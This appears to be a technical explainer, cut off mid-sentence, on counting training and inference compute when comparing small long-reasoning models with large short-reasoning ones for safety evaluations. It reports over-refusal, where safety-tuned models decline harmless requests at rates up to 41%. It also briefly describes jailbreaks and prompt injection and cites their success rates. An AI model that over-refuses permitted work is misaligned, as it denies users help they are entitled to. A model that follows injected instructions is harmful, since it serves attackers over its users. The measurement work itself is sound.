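# Comparing small long-thinking and large short-thinking reasoning models at equal compute

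## The question, the terms and the basic unit of compute

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers can make such a model more capable by enlarging the network or by letting it write for longer, and both use more compute. A model with 4 billion parameters that writes 4,000 tokens on a question does about as much arithmetic as a model with 32 billion parameters that writes 500. Anyone asking which of them is safer "at equal compute" still has to specify which compute is equal, because the larger model may have taken eight times as much compute to train, and the compute used for a single answer doesn't include training.

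Comparisons of this kind have so far mostly concerned ability. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra computation at answering time with a model about 14 times larger, at matched FLOPs. On competition mathematics, the small model could do better on problems where it already had some success, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems. Safety researchers who compare models of different sizes must account for compute in the same way. They face a further difficulty because the length of a model's reasoning may itself change what the model refuses.

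### Models, training and thinking

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size usually means the number of parameters, N. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some, called active parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, the count should include only the active parameters.

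In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, D tokens long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first and most compute-intensive stage of development. In the later stage, reasoning RL (reinforcement learning), the model generates many complete attempts, or rollouts, at problems with checkable answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) notes that RL often makes a model's responses considerably longer, and cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as prominent examples of models trained in these two stages.

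The intermediate steps form the chain of thought, made up of what the field calls thinking tokens. T is the number of these tokens. An experimenter can influence T through a thinking budget, which may be a hard limit or an effort setting. For example, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high modes, and *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) lists each mode as a separate entry. The number of tokens used can differ greatly from the budget. A model with a limit of 8,000 tokens may stop after 900, and the compute it uses then depends on the 900.

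### Attacks and refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards and obtain harmful content. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Developers have made some progress against prompt injection, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records falling success rates for these attacks in its Second Key Update.

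The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the behavior the attacker wants. It depends on whether an attempt means a single try or a series of tries. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection when the attacker has ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed under 7% of the time, so two studies of the same model could publish very different figures and both be right.

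A model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks, and over-refuses when it declines a harmless request. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on attack success rate but is useless, so *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measures both compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of benign ones. It tests each model on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign ones, and lower rates are better on both measures. Measuring only one can hide a large problem with the other. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both withstood all of the most direct attacks in the test, but over-refusal rose from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

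### Two operations per parameter to run, six to train

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. When a token passes through such a matrix, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product joins a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOPs per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts in just this way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reach the same figure from an inventory of the network's parts. Their expression for the forward pass, the run from input to prediction, is

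C_forward ≈ 2N + 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model

where n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx the number of tokens in the context and d_model the width of the vectors that pass between layers. The second term belongs to attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it, since their contexts were short relative to the width of their models; long chains of thought bring it back, along with other corrections to the rule. To a first approximation a chain of T tokens costs 2NT FLOPs, and *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) adopts that figure for the thinking phase.

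Training on a token costs about three times as much as processing it. The model makes its prediction in a forward pass, at 2N. A backward pass then carries the error in that prediction from the last layer to the first, and each layer on the way needs two matrix products. One shows how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. The other shows how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and so which way to adjust them. Each of these products takes as much arithmetic as the forward one. A layer with n parameters therefore costs 2n + 2n + 2n = 6n FLOPs per token, a derivation that *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, sets out in these terms. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the same reason for the doubled backward pass. For the whole model and the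 whole training text,

C_train ≈ 6ND

*Truncate or Not?* (2026) still describes two FLOPs per parameter for the forward pass and four for the backward pass as the usual convention, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) bases its account of reasoning-model training on the same two operations per parameter.

Studies differ on whether the parameter count N includes the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into vectors. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left them out, whereas the later Chinchilla study of training budgets counted them. The table tends to be a larger share of a small model than of a large one, so using different definitions for the two models would bias the comparison.

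### Why safety researchers run into the question

If a 32-billion-parameter model refuses more harmful requests than a 4-billion-parameter model from a different developer, size is a weak explanation for the difference. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, even across generations and sizes, and attributes this to the safety training that each developer applies after pretraining. The effect of size is inconsistent even within families. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, found that Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points across the features it measured. Between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the average difference was 8.7 points, and the share of refusals with an apology or expression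 of regret rose from 14% to 61%.

The natural remedy is a size ladder, a set of models from one family that share a training recipe. But models trained with the same recipe do not end up thinking for the same length. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2025) applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to ladders from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with models from roughly half a billion to 8 billion parameters. Within each family, the larger models settled on shorter chains of thought. The runs lasted at most 50 training steps, so they are weak evidence of the length a model would reach in a long commercial run. *PocketRL* (2026) trained for longer and found a smaller gap in the same direction. After 500 updates, mean answers on a mathematics test were 648–673 tokens long at 1.5 billion parameters and 593–625 at 7 billion, depending on the training method.

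The same change in training can lengthen responses at one model size and shorten them at another. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) added a reward based on the model's attention patterns to GRPO, a standard RL algorithm. Responses grew 22% longer in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 8% shorter in a 4-billion-parameter one. Penalizing length directly can also affect model sizes unequally. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), the same kind of penalty cut a 7-billion-parameter model's output much more than a 1.5-billion-parameter one's.

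The amount of RL is also confounded with response length. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, describes a "length inertia" in which, without explicit control, responses kept growing during training, even on easy questions that the model already answered perfectly. This is in some tension with the convergence that Gan and colleagues saw in short runs on much smaller models. In either case, an evaluator who gives one model more RL than another should expect their response lengths to differ.

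Small models' reasoning chains are longer on average partly because small models are wrong more often. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and found that chains leading to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those leading to right ones.

This comparison matters for safety only if thinking length affects refusals, and there is some evidence that it does. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) held model size fixed and capped the chain of thought at progressively lower limits. On one set of harmful requests, attack success fell fairly steadily as the cap tightened, at all three model sizes tested. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark of deceptive reasoning, found that models with longer chains were jailbroken more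 often, but the trend disappeared when the researchers sorted each model's own attempts by length. The pattern across models may therefore reflect some other difference between them. Sorting is weaker evidence than capping because the prompt also affects chain length, but the result is still a reason not to infer a cause from a comparison of different models.

Ri and colleagues found that switching thinking on left the outcome unchanged for between 70% and 97% of prompts, and that no model improved consistently on both attack success and over-refusal. This is another reason to be careful with the word "safer". A difference in refusal between two rungs of a ladder may come from size, RL or length, and the model that refuses more may only be more cautious in general, not better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

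### Three meanings of "equal compute"

Two hypothetical dense models, trained on the same amount of text, illustrate the choices. N is the number of parameters used in the multiplications. The figures exclude the prompt and any RL.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 4 billion | 32 billion |
| Pretraining tokens (D) | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens written per answer (T) | 4,000 | 500 |
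| Inference compute per answer (2NT) | 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs | 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs |
| Pretraining compute (6ND) | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOPs | 2.88 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish either answer in about 0.03 seconds. Pretraining on the same machine would take 11 years for the small model and 91 years for the large one.

Per-answer parity means that two models use the same inference FLOPs on one answer, ignoring training. The example pair satisfies it because the small model has an eighth of the parameters and writes eight times the tokens. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trade with repeated attempts instead of longer ones, so a smaller model gets more tries from a fixed inference budget. Per-answer parity is the sensible comparison for an operator who already has both models and pays only to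 run them.

Equal training compute matters to a developer deciding what to build. In the example pair, the large model used eight times as much training compute as the small one. To make them equal, the small model would have to train on 120 trillion tokens, or the large one on only 1.875 trillion, and the two would then differ in the amount of training text as well as in size. Developers of commercial model families do not aim for equal training compute. Roberts and colleagues observe that developers deliberately train the small models in a family far beyond the customary 20 tokens per parameter so that each query takes less compute. The small model in the example was trained on 3,750 tokens per parameter and the large one on about 470.

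Lifetime parity means that two models use the same total compute for training plus all the answers they will ever give. It depends on how many answers people will request, which neither model's specification contains. If both models in the example pair serve the same number of requests, they cannot reach lifetime parity at the lengths in the table, because they use the same compute per answer and the training gap of 2.52 × 10²⁴ FLOPs remains. Lifetime parity would let the small model think for longer than 4,000 tokens, much longer if it answers few questions and barely longer if it answers trillions.

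The choice between these can reverse the result of a comparison. Boizard and colleagues compared models trained on reasoning traces with models trained on plain answers. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.4, against 53.6 for a plain-answer model with 14 billion, so reasoning looks better when models are compared by size. But "equal model size does not imply equal compute", as they put it. When they matched FLOPs, in training or at inference, the plain-answer models were at or near the best accuracy for their compute in most of the configurations they tried.

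## Counting pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute

The 6ND rule, which gave 3.6 × 10²³ and 2.88 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for pretraining the example pair, also works on real models whose developers publish parameter and token counts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used for AI models, applied it in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Using all 671 billion parameters would have inflated the figure 18-fold.

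Many developers report chip time instead of FLOPs. Converting it into FLOPs requires the chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, from which Epoch AI calculated a utilization of around 23%. Reinforcement learning may run at a quite different utilization, so two runs with equal chip-hours can differ in FLOPs.

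### Small models made from larger ones

The 6ND rule assumes that a model learned everything in its own pretraining, from text that took no compute to produce. Many small models don't fit that description. Some developers prune a large model, removing parts of the trained network and then training what is left. Others use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from text or predictions that a larger "teacher" model produced.

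Pruning can make this gap large. Suppose a developer had made the 4-billion-parameter model by pruning the 32-billion one, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens. That further training would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, but including the parent's training brings the total to 2.88 × 10²⁴, about 1,200 times as much. Nvidia developed Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model with 253 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a later analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI uses the parent's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs as the pretraining figure for Ultra. Combining the parent's token count with Ultra's smaller parameter count would have given only 2.5 × 10²⁵, which doesn't correspond to any actual training run.

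At least three amounts of compute can defensibly be counted toward a distilled model: its own training, the teacher's generation of the training examples, and the teacher's pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek distilled several smaller models from R1. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that DeepSeek assembled 804,745 worked examples for fine-tuning, averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. If the 4-billion-parameter example model trained on such a set once, its own training would take 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A teacher with R1's 37 billion active parameters would need another 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to generate the tokens. The teacher's pretraining took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

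Counting only the tokens DeepSeek kept underestimates the compute used to create the training data, because the company sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only correct ones. It reports using about 5,000 GPU-hours to create the data. At DeepSeek-V3's pretraining utilization, that would be 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 20 times the compute needed to generate the kept tokens once. The difference presumably comes partly from low utilization and partly from rejected responses, but the published figures don't separate the two.

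Counting the teacher's pretraining compute can reverse a comparison. If all of it were added to the small example model's total, that total would rise from 3.6 × 10²³ to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than the large model's 2.88 × 10²⁴. But the teacher also serves its own users and perhaps a dozen other student models, and there is no natural way to divide its pretraining compute among them.

How much of the teacher's compute to count depends on the question. A developer who already has access to a teacher needs to count only the compute used to train the student and generate the teacher's tokens. A researcher who wants to know how much compute lies behind a model's behavior has to count the whole lineage, because the student may have learned its refusals as well as its mathematics from the teacher. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act leans towards a broad count, including synthetic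 data generation and fine-tuning alongside pretraining in a model's cumulative training compute. That covers the tokens a teacher generates, but not clearly the teacher's own pretraining. For a safety comparison, it is safest to choose models with the same kind of lineage or, failing that, to publish both totals.

### What a rollout token costs

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the RL algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes a group of rollouts for each problem. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score to measure how good or bad the rollout is relative to the others.

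Generating a rollout token takes 2N FLOPs and learning from it takes 6N, as in pretraining, so the basic total is 8N per rollout token. The 6N includes a second forward pass over the same token because the backward pass needs intermediate values that fast text-generation software doesn't store. Large systems often generate and train on separate chips, as Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

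Some recipes add further forward passes. Many penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself, the reference policy, which must then process every rollout at another 2N FLOPs per token. The update rule also compares each token's current probability with its probability under the old policy, the slightly earlier version of the model that generated it. Recomputing the old probabilities instead of saving them adds another 2N. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reference penalty for easy problems but omitted it for hard ones to keep training stable.

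Scoring is almost free when a program compares the final answer with a known one. A learned reward model is itself a neural network, and with N_r parameters it costs about 2N_r per token. Putting these together,

C_RL ≈ (2 + 2s + 6ku) × N × R + 2N_r × R

where R is the number of rollout tokens generated, s the number of extra scoring passes, k the share of tokens that the trainer keeps and u the number of times it learns from each kept token. The last term disappears with a rule-based reward. For 100 billion rollout tokens, the example pair would use:

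| Recipe | FLOPs per rollout token | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update, nothing discarded | 8N | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 2.56 × 10²² |
| One extra scoring pass | 10N | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10²² |
| Half the rollouts discarded before the update | 5N | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Four updates on every rollout | 26N | 1.04 × 10²² | 8.32 × 10²² |
| One update, plus a 7-billion-parameter reward model | 8N + 14 billion | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²² |

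The reward model adds 44% to the small model's compute and 5% to the large model's. Using the same reward model for every model size therefore increases RL compute by a larger percentage for smaller models.

Rollouts are often discarded because, when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, each score equals the group average and the update is zero. Khatri and colleagues drop such groups from the batch, which saves the 6N for training but not the 2N already used for generation. An alternative, which they attribute to a recipe called DAPO, is to keep sampling new problems until the batch is full. If half the rollouts are discarded, this method uses 10N for each token it trains on.

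The share that survives depends on the model's ability, so it will differ between sizes. If attempts are independent and come in groups of 16, a model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 right in 44% of groups, and one that solves it 2% of the time will get all 16 wrong in 72% of groups. A problem set that suits the 32-billion-parameter model could make most of the 4-billion-parameter model's rollouts useless, and easy problems can do the same to the larger model's rollouts.

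The number of updates is easy to misread. In one setting that Khatri and colleagues tested, the model generated rollouts for 384 problems, and the trainer then made eight updates, each on a different 48 of them. The trainer learned from each token only once, so the compute stays at 8N per token. If each update had used the whole batch, the compute would have been 50N per token. A paper that reports only "updates per batch" therefore leaves a sixfold uncertainty in the compute.

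### Equal steps, equal tokens and equal FLOPs

A researcher who wants to give two models "the same amount of RL" can hold the number of update steps equal, or the number of rollout tokens, or the FLOPs. These coincide only if the models have the same size and write rollouts of the same length. Suppose the example pair trains in batches of 1,000 rollouts, which average 4,000 tokens for the small model and 2,000 for the large one. The direction fits the shorter chains that Gan and colleagues saw in larger models, though the size of the gap is invented. The small model trains for 25,000 steps, which produces 100 billion rollout tokens and costs 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The large model's run then depends on the control:

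| Held equal | Large model's steps | Large model's rollout tokens | Large model's RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 25,000 | 50 billion | 1.28 × 10²² |
| Rollout tokens | 50,000 | 100 billion | 2.56 × 10²² |
| RL FLOPs | 6,250 | 12.5 billion | 3.2 × 10²¹ |

The large model gets eight times as many steps under equal tokens as under equal FLOPs. Matching steps and batch sizes is the natural choice for someone who suspects that RL itself weakens or strengthens refusals, because both models then receive the same number of updates and are trained on the same number of attempts. Equal FLOPs suits a developer with a fixed budget.

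Estimates of RL compute made before training are unreliable when rollouts lengthen during the run. Guo and colleagues report that responses from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Epoch AI put the average over the run at around 4,000 tokens and the length near the end at around 8,000. If length had risen in a straight line from 500 to 8,000, an estimate based on the first steps would be more than eight times too low, and one based on the last steps would be nearly twice too high. If two models' responses lengthen at different rates, compute that matches at the start of training will no longer match by the end.

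Cheng, Xie and colleagues budget in rollouts because nobody can reliably predict the token total before the run. Khatri and colleagues instead cut thinking off at 12,288 tokens in most of their runs, which makes compute use far more predictable. But when they raised the generation limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first and reached higher final performance. A tight cap could therefore disadvantage whichever model benefits more from long rollouts. Logging the tokens that each run generated, kept and reused avoids this problem, but the total is known only after the run.

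### Dividing a fixed RL budget

Two training runs with the same total compute can divide it differently. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the total into search (writing rollouts), learning (updating the model) and reward (running any reward model). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. To keep FLOPs roughly equal, they made the number of training steps inversely proportional to model size. In one setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 140 steps, which by their rule means 70 steps for the 3-billion model and 30 for the 7-billion one.

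The study's main quantity is the update share, the fraction of the budget used for learning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs with rule-based rewards had an update share of about 0.72. The share was about 0.44 in the best runs with a process reward model, a second network with 7 billion parameters that scores the intermediate steps of a solution.

Wilhelm and Kao warn against concluding that training with a process reward model works best with less learning and more search, and their own formulas give a strong reason for the warning. They count an update with LoRA at a little over 85% of the compute of a full one. With the usual 2 FLOPs per parameter for generation and 6 for a full update, a run that learns once from every token has a fixed update share of 5.1/7.1, or 0.72. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model also reads everything that a 3-billion-parameter model writes,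 the share falls to 0.43. The two reported optima are very close to these calculated shares, so they may be weak evidence about how best to train.

The experiments were also very small. Judging by their labels, the budgets were around 10¹⁶ FLOPs, several hundred thousand times less than the small example model's RL run. Each problem got two rollouts of at most 2,048 tokens, and few runs were repeated with different random seeds. On 500 test problems, the best accuracy for each kind of reward ranged from 0.698 to 0.714, a spread smaller than the sampling error. When Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict reward from the update share in data pooled across model sizes, a constant predicted held-out runs better than any of their curves. Their recommendation that papers publish the three-way split alongside the total is still sound. In a safety study that compared two model sizes with the same reward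 model, the total alone would not show how much of the small model's budget went to the reward model.

### What the same RL compute buys at different sizes

The widest size ladder comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and ran each configuration three times. Their measure, L, is the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong. Over the range they trained, it falls with RL compute C along a line on logarithmic axes:

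log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model of size N, and k(N) is the learning efficiency, which says how steeply errors fall as compute grows. It increases with size but levels off:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, K_max. In one fit for base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀ is 13.1 billion. If the example pair behaved like Qwen2.5, the 4-billion-parameter model would have an efficiency of 0.032 and the 32-billion-parameter model 0.096. Ten times the RL compute would then cut errors by about 7% in the small model and 20% in the large one. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but with a lower maximum efficiency of 0.07 to 0.09. The constants therefore differ between model families, even if the shape of the formula stays the same.

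At equal RL compute, the larger model generally performed better, but the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one early on because each of its steps used fewer FLOPs, so it could take more of them. The larger model overtook it later. A comparison of those two sizes at a single budget could therefore have favored either one, depending on the budget.

Tan and colleagues count 6N FLOPs per token and leave out generation. This does little harm within their study, since adding 2N or 4N for every model would shift all the curves by the same amount without changing their slopes, but it matters to anyone who adds their FLOPs to pretraining or inference compute. A bigger limitation for this comparison is that "equal compute" means equal RL compute and leaves out pretraining. In the example pair, the large model's extra pretraining, 2.52 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, is nearly 800 times the small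 model's entire RL run. Larger models began RL with fewer errors because of this uncounted pretraining. The gains were also narrow. Training on mathematics barely changed scores on code and science questions, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Some evidence goes against a general advantage for size. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied RL until it stopped helping. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from it than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from RL. A comparison of two small models can't overturn results from a series reaching 72 billion parameters, and gain at convergence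 is a different measure from slope. But the result suggests that two models with the same 6ND can respond very differently to identical RL because of their pretraining text.

#### Curves that level off

A straight line on logarithmic axes cannot continue forever when the score has a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve instead, relating the pass rate R_C on held-out problems to the RL compute C:

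R_C − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. The model has made half its eventual gain when C reaches C_mid, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. With B near 2, about the value for the preferred recipe, ScaleRL, reaching 90% of the gain takes three times C_mid and reaching 99% takes ten times. ScaleRL came out of more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the result at 100,000.

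They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, measured in GPU-hours. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently than dense ones, so the ratio in FLOPs might favor Scout even more. But this comparison again leaves out pretraining, where Scout's active parameters alone mean that each token takes about twice as much compute.

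The RL training recipe matters as well as the amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of loss function, the numerical precision of the last layer and the batch size could all change the performance ceiling. In one test, higher precision alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Two developers who use equal FLOPs on RL may therefore approach different ceilings, and the performance gap will widen the longer they train.

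In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute and often could hardly tell them apart over the range used for fitting. When they extended training to almost twice that compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one on mathematics and code levelled off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores less reliably. All of this work concerns tasks with checkable answers, so it is not evidence that refusal rates follow either curve.

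#### How many attempts per problem

*IsoCompute Playbook* examines how to divide a budget of rollouts, a choice that most comparisons fix by default. The budget is the product of problems per batch, rollouts per problem and update steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues varied all three over about 120,000 GPU-hours, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off. With 32 problems per batch, it reached 512 on easy problems, which the untrained model solved 30–60% of the time, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. On hard problems, with success rates of about 6% or less, it levelled off at a lower number.

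The extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, so all four of its test answers were right more often. On hard problems, they helped it find at least one right answer where it had found none. Very large groups wasted compute on hard problems because many attempts went to problems that gave no signal.

Tests over narrower ranges of rollouts per problem found weaker effects. Khatri and colleagues varied the number from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, and the fitted curves hardly changed. Tan and colleagues tried 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models, however, and found that the best number rose with the budget. Comparing model sizes is difficult in practice because the same problem set can be easy for a 32-billion-parameter model and hard for a 4-billion-parameter one. Giving both the same number of rollouts per problem keeps the recipe the same, but it may train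 one of them closer to its best than the other.

### How much RL real models have had

Developers seldom publish enough to apply the formula, so estimates can involve a lot of guesswork, as Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero did. Epoch AI took about 8,000 update steps and an average length of about 4,000 tokens from DeepSeek's plots. For the batch, it used figures from DeepSeek's earlier work, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, and described this as the largest uncertainty. It arrived at 2 trillion rollout tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. The calculation uses 8 FLOPs per active parameter and token, the same total as the basic recipe above, but with a different breakdown. It counts 4 for generation, because V3's attention mechanism roughly doubles the compute needed, and 4 for the backward pass, with no second forward pass.

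The estimate can be checked against chip time that DeepSeek disclosed later in 2025. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the R1-Zero run used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. The further RL for R1 used the same chips for 80 hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took the 5,000 GPU-hours mentioned earlier. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This matches the training cost given in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which appeared with the *Nature* version in September 2025.

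Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs is too high. Performing that many in 101,000 chip-hours would require each chip to average 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, more than the peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI assumed. At the 23% utilization of pretraining, the same hours yield 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 4% of V3's pretraining compute. Even 4% is probably an overestimate, since generating text usually keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Khatri and colleagues calculate 3.75% from GPU-hours. Epoch AI's error most likely comes from the borrowed batch size.

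Epoch AI's later analysis adds two more models:

| Model | Pretraining compute | RL compute | RL as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from estimated rollouts | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from published GPU-hours at 23% utilization | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | about 4% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 4 × 10²⁵ (parent model) | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1% |
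| Phi-4-reasoning | not given | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |

The Llama-Nemotron figure is based on the 140,000 H100 hours that Nvidia reported and an assumed utilization of 30%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion parameters, and its RL lasted only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI took a typical attempt length of 10,000 tokens from the middle of a published graph and counted 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Counting 8 instead would raise the Phi-4-reasoning estimate to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a minor difference.

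These last two shares look tiny partly because both models were trained on data from other reasoning models before their own RL. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron on data generated by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. A model trained this way can learn to reason well with hardly any RL of its own. Comparing Phi-4-reasoning with R1 on RL compute alone would therefore mean comparing two different ways of acquiring the skill.

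All these figures cover only final training runs, not the experiments that led to them. They describe models from early 2025, when Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that spending on the RL stage was still small for every company. But the stage was growing fast. OpenAI showed a tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3, which Epoch AI takes to mean RL compute, but gave no absolute amounts. Epoch AI estimated that if such increases continued every few months, RL compute would match the total compute of the largest training runs in perhaps a year. A few percent is therefore a poor estimate of RL's share of training compute for a frontier model of late 2026.

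For models that follow the basic recipe, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute is 8NR/(6ND) = 4R/(3D), which doesn't depend on model size. For either model in the example pair, 100 billion rollout tokens add 0.9% to pretraining compute, and RL would match pretraining at 11.25 trillion rollout tokens. If both models get the same number of rollout tokens, their total training compute still differs by a factor of eight, however large R becomes. If they get equal RL FLOPs instead, that factor shrinks as RL compute grows.

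## Counting the compute of one answer

The 2N rule applies to every token a model processes, including the prompt, the chain of thought and the final answer. The two example models use equal compute when the small one generates 4,000 tokens and the large one generates 500, but this leaves out the prompt. If both models first process a 1,000-token prompt, the small model's total rises from 3.2 × 10¹³ to 4.0 × 10¹³ FLOPs and the large model's rises to 9.6 × 10¹³, because each prompt token takes eight times as much compute in the large model. The small model would then have to generate 11,000 tokens to use as much compute as the large one. Prompts in safety tests can be much longer. In a prompt-injection test, for example, the model may process a whole web page before it starts its chain of thought.

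### What attention adds

The 2N rule counts only multiplications by parameters. In attention, the model also multiplies numbers it has computed from the text, and this work grows with the length of the text. For each new token, every layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then uses the results to take a weighted average of those tokens' values. Serving software keeps the old keys and values in memory, called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

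Comparing a query with one key takes a multiplication and an addition for each number in the list, or 2 × d_attn FLOPs. Here d_attn, the attention width, is the number of attention heads times the size of each head. Blending in the matching value takes the same again. With c tokens in the context,

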